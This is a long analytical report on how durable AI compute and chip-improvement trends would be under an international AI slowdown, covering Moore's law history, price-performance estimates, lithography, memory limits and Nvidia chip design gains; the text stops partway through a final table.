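# Moore's law under a global AI slowdown: how durable are compute trends?

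## What compute growth consists of and what a slowdown could restrict

Computer hardware has improved exponentially since the 1960s. Engineers have fitted more components onto each chip, the price of a calculation has fallen, and since 2023 the total computing power of the AI chips sold has more than doubled every year. AI developers need this computing power, or compute, to train models and run them for users. Some researchers argue that advanced AI is so dangerous that governments should agree internationally to slow or halt its development. If they did, would hardware keep improving?

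Whether chips keep improving affects how long a slowdown could hold. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding a project of that size. If chips keep getting faster and cheaper, the same project needs fewer chips and less money each year, and more organizations can afford to attempt it in secret.

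### The basic quantities

People use "hardware progress" for several quantities that do not always move together. The best known is the number of transistors (the microscopic switches that a chip computes with) on a chip. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that it would double every year for the next decade, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Intel calls the law a projection, not a natural phenomenon, and says that it became a target for the company and its competitors. So the trend has always depended on people paying engineers to continue it.

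AI developers care about transistors because of the arithmetic they perform. This is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications a chip can do each second. The figure depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI. The common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so some of the growth in FLOP/s came from using less precise numbers rather than from Moore's law.

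Price-performance is the FLOP/s (or an equivalent measure) that a buyer gets for each inflation-adjusted dollar. It can improve even when new chips cost far more than their predecessors. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, released its P100 at $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 at $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Two further quantities describe the world's whole supply. Compute output is the total computing power of the AI chips made or sold in a year. Compute stock is the total computing power of all working AI chips at a given time. To compare different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

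An invented example shows how any of these can grow while another stays the same. Suppose one factory makes all the world's AI chips. Last year it sold 1,000 at $10,000 each, and at the end of the year buyers had 3,000 in working order. The table shows four scenarios for this year, with one of last year's chips as the unit of computing power and assuming no chips wear out.

| What happens this year | Transistors per chip | Price-performance | Compute output | Compute stock |
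|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers spend twice as much on the same chip | Same | Same | Doubles to 2,000 | Rises to 5,000 |
| The factory halves its price and sells the same number | Same | Doubles | Same, 1,000 | Rises to 4,000 |
| A new chip has twice the transistors and speed at twice the price, and buyers spend the same | Doubles | Same | Same, 1,000 | Rises to 4,000 |
| A government halves the number of chips the factory may make | Same | Same | Halves to 500 | Rises to 3,500 |

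The stock rises in every row, even when output falls, because each year's chips join those already in use. This effect is large at current growth rates. If annual output has grown 2.5× a year for a long time, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the computing power ever sold, and the latest two years' chips make up 84%. If output then stayed flat, the stock would still grow by 60% the next year and by about 38% the year after, ignoring wear. If the factories closed, the stock would stay near its peak until chips began to fail. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, although experts dispute the exact figure.

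### How much of the growth is money

A simple identity links output to money:

compute output = spending × price-performance

Spending, in dollars per year, times price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar, is by definition the FLOP/s that buyers add in a year. Growth factors also multiply, so if spending doubles and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much, the FLOP/s added per year triples.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, compute output is growing about 2.5× a year and price-performance about 1.49× a year. The ratio implies that spending has grown roughly 1.7× a year. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, spending accounts for about 56% of the growth in output and price-performance for about 44%.

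This figure is rough, partly because the output trend runs from 2024 into 2026 while the price-performance trend covers 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for price-performance growth is also wide, at 36% to 66% per year. That range alone would put the growth in spending anywhere from 1.5× to 1.8×.

Epoch AI's estimates of spending on each type of chip allow a more direct check. They total about $15.5 billion (in 2025 dollars) in the last quarter of 2023, $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending therefore grew about 2.5× in 2024 and 1.6× in 2025, while price-performance, on the same estimates, rose about 1.4× and then 1.8×. Price-performance contributed slightly more to compute growth than spending did in 2025 because buyers were moving to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Spending growth seems to have sped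 up again since. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% in a year, though this figure covers only one company and isn't adjusted for inflation.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 alongside a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the compute stock would grow 2.25× a year through 2027. It attributed 1.35× to more efficient chips and 1.65× to making more of them, so here too quantity contributes more than quality. The number of chips depends on manufacturing capacity as well as spending. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, so extra spending turns into extra compute only as fast as manufacturers expand.

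Price-performance depends on prices as well as physics, so policy can affect it as well as spending. Prices include profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, so the direct cost of what it sold was only about a quarter of its revenue. If competition or weak demand cut that margin to 50%, prices would fall by about half and price-performance would roughly double, without any improvement in the chips. Spending and price-performance also affect each other. Revenue from today's chips funds research on their successors, and buyers spend more partly because each generation offers better value. Governments that froze spending should therefore not expect price-performance to keep growing at 1.49× a year.

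Even so, the decomposition suggests that a slowdown could have a large effect quite quickly. A government can tax a purchase, refuse a building permit or ban an export within months, though it cannot remove engineers' knowledge of how to build existing chips. If governments held spending at its current level and price-performance somehow kept improving at its recent pace, annual output would grow about sevenfold in five years, compared with nearly 100-fold on the current trend. If price-performance instead doubled about every 2.5 years, the slower pace that Epoch AI reports for the period since the early 2010s, output would grow only fourfold. In either case most of the growth would be gone, but annual output at four to seven times today's level would still be a large challenge for a slowdown.

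### What a slowdown could restrict

Engineers at Nvidia, Google or another designer typically take a year or longer to turn their requirements for an AI chip into a blueprint of its circuit, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy research institute IAPS. Nearly all blueprints go to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which prints them layer by layer onto silicon wafers in a chip factory, or fab. For its most advanced chips, TSMC needs machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package, and the buyer installs thousands of the finished chips in a data center.

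Governments that wanted to slow AI could restrict training runs, data centers, chip production or chip research. Each restriction would affect a different part of the identity.

A cap on training runs limits how many operations a developer may use to create one model, which policy writers call total FLOP (not FLOP/s). It would affect hardware only indirectly, by removing one reason to buy chips, since the compute used to train the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, faster than chip output. But Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the companies that build those models, and companies would still want chips to run their existing models. A training cap alone would therefore leave much of the demand for chips in place.

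Limits on data centers would mainly restrict spending, because chips are of little use to buyers who have nowhere to run them. Large sites are hard to hide. The largest known one has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and a one-gigawatt site, which draws roughly as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the chips it tracked needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

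Restrictions on chip production would reduce the output of new compute but leave existing chips in service. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, because few factories and suppliers are involved. Governments might not need to restrict the fabs, since they could limit advanced packaging or HBM instead. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic (the processors themselves). A limit on packaging or HBM would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a limit on advanced fabs would also affect phones and ordinary computers.

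Restrictions on chip research would slow gains in price-performance, but only gradually. Designs already under way would keep reaching the market for a year or more, and fabs could keep making existing chips indefinitely. Governments would also struggle to decide which research to forbid, since the manufacturing advances that improve AI chips also improve phone chips.

Proposals for a slowdown can combine these measures. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes capping training, gathering chips into monitored facilities and restricting AI research. It would track new chips but not stop factories from making them.

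### Three meanings of "durable"

Whether compute trends are durable depends on what the word means, and people who disagree about it may be answering different questions.

"Durable" can mean that a trend continues during a slowdown. In this case, governments restrict AI but largely leave the chip industry alone, and the industry needs enough customers and research money to keep going. If it keeps going, unused computing power might accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capability afterwards, a danger that researchers call a hardware overhang.

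"Durable" can also mean that a trend would survive a deliberate attempt to stop it. That depends on how many factories and suppliers governments would have to control, and on whether a country outside the agreement could replace them. Chip output could keep rising for years if nobody interfered, yet collapse soon after a few governments decided to shut key factories.

Finally, a trend can be durable in that it recovers once the restrictions end. Suppose that price-performance did not improve for five years. If it then resumed its old growth rate from where it had stopped, hardware would permanently remain five years behind the path it would otherwise have followed. If engineers instead caught up with that path, each dollar would soon buy about seven times as much compute as it did during the halt, on top of the usual yearly gains.

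## The measured record of hardware progress since 1965

Estimating how a slowdown would affect hardware requires knowing how fast hardware improves without restrictions. Transistor density, computation per dollar and the speed of AI chips have all grown exponentially for long periods, but at different rates, and some of those rates have changed a lot.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a forecast that was mainly about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) reasoned that a small piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components (transistors, resistors and so on) they hold, so adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper. Beyond some number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the number that minimized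 cost per component was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

Moore's graph had only five points, which EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices* traces to particular Fairchild products. The first, from 1959, was a single transistor. The other four were integrated circuits from about 1962 to 1965, with 7, 18, 34 and 58 components (the 18 is based on a best guess at which product Moore used). The increase from 7 to 58 is almost exactly three doublings in three years. Extending the line from a single component in 1959 gives 16 doublings by 1975, or 65,536 components.

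Complexity doubled nine times in the decade after the forecast, close to the predicted ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained the sources of the growth since 1959, which totaled a factor of about 65,000. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in designing devices and circuits, which mostly meant wasting less of the surface.

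Cleverness had contributed more than either of the others, but designers of the newest memory chips had already left so little space unused that Moore expected at most another fourfold gain from it. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s. In *Moore on Moore*, a history of the law built around his own remarks, Moore attributes the popular figure of 18 months to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was estimating the performance of computers rather than the number of components on a chip.

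Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, argues that these revisions made the trend look steadier than it was. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line. He later explained that he could hardly find a product from those years that came close to what factories could have made. The omission was fair for a graph of manufacturing potential, but Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph without that qualification in two widely read articles in 1977. In his 1975 forecast, Moore got the new growth rate about right but overestimated the number of components. The memory chips he was counting on failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so growth slowed almost immediately instead of by 1980.

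The trend became more regular after that. Mollick measured the density of 43 memory chips released between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months.

### Fifty years of transistor density

Because companies now make chips of very different sizes, the number of transistors per square millimeter is a better measure of manufacturing progress than the number per chip. A widely read online essay from late 2021 plotted this density for the leading chips over fifty years and reported a doubling about every 2.5 years, with very little deviation from the trend line. The essay also put the total gain at more than 30 million-fold, which would require a doubling every two years, so the rate is less certain than the straight line suggests. Over ten years, density would grow 16-fold at the slower rate and 32-fold at the faster one.

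*The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a follow-up to the essay, reported a "stark lack of progress". The densest chip on the original plot was Apple's M1, a laptop processor released in 2020. TSMC's 3nm process node followed in 2023 and raised density by only about 35%. On the 2.5-year doubling trend, density should have quadrupled in five years.

That comparison is somewhat harsh, because the M1 was above the trend and no chips from TSMC's next node had reached buyers when the retrospective appeared. The author judged that density was below trend, but not much further below than it had often been just before a major new node. The figures for SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, are more worrying. SRAM cells in one version of the 3nm node were the same size as in the 5nm node, and TSMC and Intel promised just under 20% improvement in the next generation. The author thought the evidence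 fitted either a pause or a plateau but favored "Moore hitting issues". That reading seems reasonable, since five years allows only two doublings.

### The cost of a calculation

Buyers want transistors for the calculations they perform, and economists have tracked the price of calculation much further back than the price of transistors. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared the speed of 253 devices with that of calculation by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. By this measure, the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006.

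Almost all of that fall came after the Second World War. Before it, calculating devices improved by only around 3% a year, about as fast as the economy in general. Statistical tests date the acceleration to about 1944, although they can't clearly separate that year from nearby ones. In 1944 the new computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes. The transistor arrived in 1947 and the integrated circuit more than a decade later, so rapid price declines began before Moore's law and have continued through several changes of technology.

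The price of computing also fell much less steadily than transistor counts grew. Nordhaus's figures imply that the computing power a dollar bought grew about 33% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s, but 110% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. His early figures are rough, and the tasks used to measure performance changed over time, from adding columns of numbers to simulating car crashes. Still, measurement errors would have to be very large to explain a threefold difference. Steady growth in transistor counts evidently does not guarantee steady gains in price-performance.

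*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the series to 2022 for the central processors (CPUs) that run ordinary software. Averaged over four standard benchmark tests, the cost of computation fell about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (The paper's tables give base-10 logarithms, converted here to percentages.) In that last period, costs still fell by 9% to 11% a year on the tests that reward a chip for doing many tasks at once, but rose on one test of single-task speed.

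Costs fell faster for graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations in parallel and which most AI developers now use. Coyle and Hampton found that these costs fell by about 28% a year up to 2015 and 17% a year from then to 2022. The decline slowed, as it did for CPUs, but buyers who could move their work from CPUs to GPUs, including AI developers, continued to get much more for their money each year.

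### AI chips

The most detailed record of AI chips covers only Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles specifications for 102 data center chips that the company released between 2007 and 2025. It fits an exponential trend to each characteristic, both for all the chips and for only the best chip of each year.

| Characteristic | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Growth per year, best chips |
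|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit precision | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% |
| Speed at 32-bit precision | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 30% |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years | 23% |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between memory and processor. At the rates for all chips, 16-bit speed grows about 127-fold in ten years, but bandwidth grows less than 8-fold. A processor that is waiting for data gains nothing from faster arithmetic, so the speeds in the first two rows increasingly overstate what a chip can do on tasks that move a lot of data. Per dollar, memory size improved by 9% a year and bandwidth by 8%, compared with 41% for 16-bit speed.

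Some of the growth in speed came from changes that Nvidia can't repeat. Its chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic until 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for earlier chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that specialize in multiplying grids of numbers, the main operation in AI. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Without them, the best chips would have improved by about 48% a year instead of 69%. Engineers may find other such changes, but anyone who extends the full 69% into a forecast is assuming that they will.

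The Epoch AI study behind the 49% figure for price-performance measures how much performance the average dollar bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models from several companies, and divides by what buyers spent on them. The result rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

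### Why the estimates differ

The table below compares the recent estimates of price-performance. All of them are adjusted for inflation except those from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Gain per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, on benchmark tests | 2015–2022 | 3% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 32-bit peak speed | 2015–2022 | 21% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 32-bit peak speed | 2007–2025 | 31% |
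| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 16-bit peak speed | 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Epoch AI | Average AI chip purchase, peak bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% |

Number precision explains some of the largest disagreements. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, or about 138% a year, a trend known as Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Nvidia compared 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip, and counted a feature that doubles the theoretical speed when at least half the numbers are zero. Shorter numbers account for a factor of about four. Without that and the doubling, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that designers can't keep shortening numbers indefinitely.

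Epoch AI deals with this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so a chip gets no credit for running twice as fast on numbers half as long. The correction is imperfect when halving the bits more than doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so using its 4-bit speed raises its score by over 50%. Epoch AI's figures for the GB300, the same chip in a larger server system, appear to use the 4-bit speed. The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, so buyers who still compute at 8 bits gained less than the average suggests.

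All the GPU figures in the table are also based on peak speeds from specification sheets. Nvidia calculates these at a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. This wouldn't affect growth rates if real performance were always the same fraction of the peak, but the slow growth of memory bandwidth gives some reason to think the fraction has been falling for certain tasks. Better software raises it. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not measure the net effect because no benchmark covers chips from the whole period.

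Prices are harder to establish than speeds. Nvidia rarely publishes them for its best chips, and the MIT team had to exclude about a third of its chips from the per-dollar analysis. Epoch AI estimates what each chip cost its main owner. For Nvidia's chips, that includes Nvidia's profit. Google used its own chips or rented them out, so Epoch AI counts only what Google paid its manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If the GB300 were instead priced at its production cost, which is about a quarter of its price judging by Nvidia's gross margin, it would offer more performance per dollar than the TPU v6e.

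A better chip also takes time to raise average performance per dollar. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia's first Blackwell systems offered nearly twice as much performance per dollar as the H100, yet about half of all spending still went to the H100 and the closely related H200. Another tenth went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. The H20 offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. A study that counts every model once, regardless of sales, does not capture these delays.

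Estimates of price-performance agree more closely than estimates of speed. An older Epoch AI study of many kinds of AI hardware found that 32-bit speed grew 28% a year, while the MIT team found 51% for Nvidia's data-center chips. For 32-bit speed per dollar, the two estimates are 30% and 31%. Data-center chips improved faster than other hardware, but their prices also rose faster. The evidence therefore supports fairly well a long-run gain of about 30% a year in 32-bit price-performance. Higher price-performance estimates depend on lower-precision numbers, specialized circuits or the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

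### How much weight the trends can bear

Epoch AI's series covers twelve quarters and includes one major change of chip generation. A trend fitted to the quarters up to mid-2024 would show performance per dollar nearly flat, while one starting in mid-2024 would show it almost doubling every year. Even the average over the whole period depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year, but a line fitted to all twelve quarters gives 49%. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for nearly 80% of spending, and the quarterly gain in performance per dollar had dropped from about 16% to 2–3%.

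The confidence interval of 36% to 66% doesn't reflect this problem, because it measures how well a line fits those three years rather than how much better the next generation of chips will be. Adjacent quarters also contain mostly the same chips at the same assumed prices, so the twelve quarters are not independent observations. The range of plausible rates should include the long-run 30%. After five years at that rate, price-performance would be only about half what it would be at 49%.

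The sixty-year record is much stronger evidence. It covers at least 24 doublings of transistor density, during which engineers repeatedly overcame obstacles that experts expected to stop them. According to Mollick, chip makers in the late 1970s thought that printing patterns with light would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on replacements, but the industry still prints with light today. When CPUs almost stopped getting cheaper per calculation, AI developers already had GPUs available. This record is a reason to be cautious about predicting that technical limits will soon end hardware progress.

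But throughout those sixty years, chip companies wanted to continue the trend and had customers who would pay for it. *Moore on Moore* describes a cycle in which better chips enlarge the market, and sales pay for the research and factories that produce even better chips. The cycle needs ever more money because, by a common rule of thumb, the cost of a new fab doubles every four years. Companies also had to keep up with rivals, and Mollick gives foreign competition much of the credit for maintaining the pace from the late 1970s.

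A slowdown could weaken all of these at once, and the record includes no period when governments tried to do that worldwide. Demand grew throughout the record, so we can't tell from it how fast chips would improve if demand fell. The US export controls on China that began in 2022 are the closest thing to a test, but they held back one country while the rest of the industry kept expanding.

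## How chips improve from one generation to the next

An AI chip can beat its predecessor because its transistors are smaller or waste less power, because it contains more silicon, because its memory is faster, or because its circuits do simpler arithmetic. Some of these gains can be repeated many more times than others. Engineers have doubled the density of transistors more than twenty times, but they can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice before it is a single bit. We need to know which kind of gain has produced recent progress to judge what a slowdown would interrupt.

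### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor made it better in nearly every respect. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and several colleagues explained why in 1974. A chip uses most of its energy charging and discharging its transistors and wires, and the power this takes is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second.

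Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old length and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance C then falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to about 0.5, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor therefore uses about half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip and the power per square millimeter stays the same. Each generation of this process, called Dennard scaling, gave a chip 2.8 times as much switching for the same heat.

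It failed in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and it leaks more if engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, however small it is. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power when features were a micrometer wide to about 10% at a tenth of that size. (CMOS is the standard type of chip circuit, which pairs two complementary kinds of transistor.)

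Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage and switching speed, the same shrink cuts each transistor's power by only 30% while doubling the number of transistors, so the chip produces 40% more heat per square millimeter. Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* describes as flat since 2004. Since then, extra transistors have mostly helped programs that can do many calculations at once. AI is one of these, which is partly why GPUs kept improving after CPUs slowed down.

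### Printing finer patterns

To make transistors smaller, a fab has to print finer patterns. Its lithography machines shine light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The smallest feature they can print is approximately

feature size = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process but can't go much below 0.25 in a single exposure.

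For years the most advanced fabs used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. For patterns too fine to print in one exposure, they used multiple patterning, which splits a layer's pattern across two or more precisely aligned exposures. This worked well enough that the industry repeatedly put off the move to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. But every extra exposure takes time and money and can introduce defects. Intel was slow to adopt EUV and suffered years of delay as a result, according to More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026).

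EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, use the same light but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula above, that shrinks the smallest printable feature by 40%, so one exposure can replace two or three. In July, ASML announced that Intel was printing some layers of a laptop processor this way and shipping the processor to customers (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). ASML (2026) reported that Intel had put more than a million wafers through High-NA machines by September, although that total includes tests and research.

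It isn't clear yet that High-NA saves money. Each machine costs about $380 million, at least twice as much as a standard EUV machine. More Than Moore cites an estimate that one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a standard one, which would make it worthwhile for most layers only from around 2030. LaPedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that TSMC has no near-term plan to use High-NA because of the expense.

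High-NA also has a disadvantage for AI chips. Its optics can print an area of only 429 square millimeters at once, half the previous maximum of 858. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so a fab would have to print a chip of that size in two halves and stitch them together. Intel and ASML are working on stitching and on larger masks.

Chipmakers can improve chips repeatedly by printing finer features, but each improvement has required a more expensive machine. Imec, a Belgian chip research institute, expects High-NA to serve several process generations into the 2030s. Lithography could therefore keep improving chips for some years even if nobody develops a successor to High-NA.

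### New transistors and wiring

Engineers have also reduced leakage by changing the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate (the electrode that turns the current on and off) touches the channel only from above. In the 2010s fabs moved to FinFETs, in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type, as many as the H100 has, would leak about 520 watts. The same number would leak about 0.01 watts at the rate measured in one kind of FinFET.

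The FinFET has now reached its limits, so at 2nm TSMC has switched to nanosheets, thin horizontal strips that the gate surrounds completely. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports that the new process runs 15% faster than 3nm or uses 30% less power, and fits at least 15% more transistors into the same area. TSMC calls this a full-node improvement, though under Dennard scaling a full node doubled the density.

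Chips used to carry both power and signal wires on the front. Intel's 18A process also moves the power wires to the back, which lowers resistance and leaves more room for signal wires. Designers can then make circuits smaller without shrinking the transistors, but this is a one-time gain.

Even when new nodes do increase density, they have done less and less for cost and power. The article *Defying Moore* gives these estimates, relative to a 12nm process:

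| | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Switching delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Between 5nm and 3nm, transistor area fell by more than a third, but cost per transistor fell only 4% and power did not fall. The cost figures are uncertain. Multiplying the wafer price by the area would put the cost of a 3nm transistor at 0.37 instead of 0.50, while according to an industry estimate that Constantin cites, cost per transistor has risen since 2011. By all of these estimates, new nodes no longer make transistors much cheaper.

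### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

The SRAM built into processors is the clearest case of a trend that has stalled. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, whose strengths must be balanced so that the processor can read the bit without disturbing it but can still overwrite it. These cells shrank along with everything else for decades, but the cell in N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3nm process, measured 0.021 square micrometers, the same as at 5nm. Another 3nm version reduced it by only 5%, to 0.0199. The density of whole chips was supposed to rise 1.6 to 1.7 times over the same step, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022).

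TSMC's 2nm SRAM cell is still 0.021 square micrometers. TSMC's *Memory*, a summary of the company's research, reports that overall SRAM density rose by a factor of 1.1 through better design. Nanosheets allow 512 cells to share a wire that could previously serve 256, so the memory needs less supporting circuitry. The gain of almost 20% that some observers expected seems to come from comparing TSMC's new figure with an outside estimate for the old process.

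The stall matters more with each generation because SRAM takes up a growing share of the chip. WikiChip Fuse estimates the area of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. At 16nm, the chip covers 255 square millimeters, and SRAM takes up 18% of it. At 5nm, it covers 56 square millimeters, and SRAM takes up 22%. At 3nm, the other circuits shrink but the SRAM doesn't, so the chip covers 44 square millimeters and SRAM takes up nearly 30%.

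SRAM limited density gains even before its cells stopped shrinking. TSMC advertised a 1.8-fold increase in density for its 5nm process, but Apple's first phone processor to use it achieved only a 1.49-fold increase. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* attributes the difference to SRAM.

Designers can work around the problem by stacking memory on the processor. In 2022 AMD began bonding a separate piece of SRAM on top of some of its processors. This puts more memory close to the processor, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon. When SRAM cells were still shrinking, a new node provided more memory at little extra cost.

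### More silicon and stacked memory

A chip can also improve by being bigger. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the largest one a fab can print in a single exposure is 858 square millimeters. Since the H100 was already close to that, Nvidia built its successor, Blackwell, from two full-size dies in one package. A link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as one chip.

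Nvidia had put two dies on one board before, but the connection between them was relatively slow, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. They also note that splitting a chip into smaller dies can save money, because a defect then ruins less silicon. Using two dies of maximum size doesn't bring this saving. Designers can keep adding dies, but each one needs its own silicon, power and space in the package, so they can repeat this gain only as long as buyers pay for it.

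Memory has improved in a similar way. High-bandwidth memory is fast because each stack has a very wide connection to the processor. Designers can make it faster still by adding stacks and speeding up each connection. The H100 has five active stacks and can move 3.35 terabytes per second. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has eight stacks, each with a connection about 1.5 times as fast, and can move 8 terabytes per second.

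Manufacturers can add capacity by making the stacks taller. Blackwell Ultra, the next version, uses stacks of 12 dies to hold 288 gigabytes, 50% more than the B200, but NVIDIA lists the same bandwidth for both, 8 terabytes per second. Heat limits the height of the stacks, because warm memory loses its data faster and must be refreshed more often, which heats it further. The density of memory cells is doubling only about once a decade.

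Slow memory can cancel much of the benefit of a better process. *Defying Moore* models a chip that moves from 12nm to 3nm while its memory bandwidth stays the same. Calculation becomes 14.5 times as fast. But if the chip originally spent 64% of its time calculating, 26% moving data and 10% on other delays, the whole task runs only about 2.9 times as fast. A buyer who expected speed to double in each of three generations would have expected it to run eight times as fast. Even infinitely fast calculation would not shorten the time spent moving data.

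### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Most recent gains in AI chips came from changing what the transistors do. An ordinary processor spends far more energy fetching and organizing an instruction than doing the arithmetic. In one clock cycle, a first-generation Tensor Core multiplies two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The energy spent organizing the work is then spread across all of them.

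Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated how much each kind of change contributed over a decade. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for Dally's talk, traces the speed of a single chip running AI models from about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, gives the breakdown of this thousandfold gain:

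| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats (32-bit to 8-bit) | 16× |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× |
| Manufacturing (28nm to 5nm) | 2.5× |

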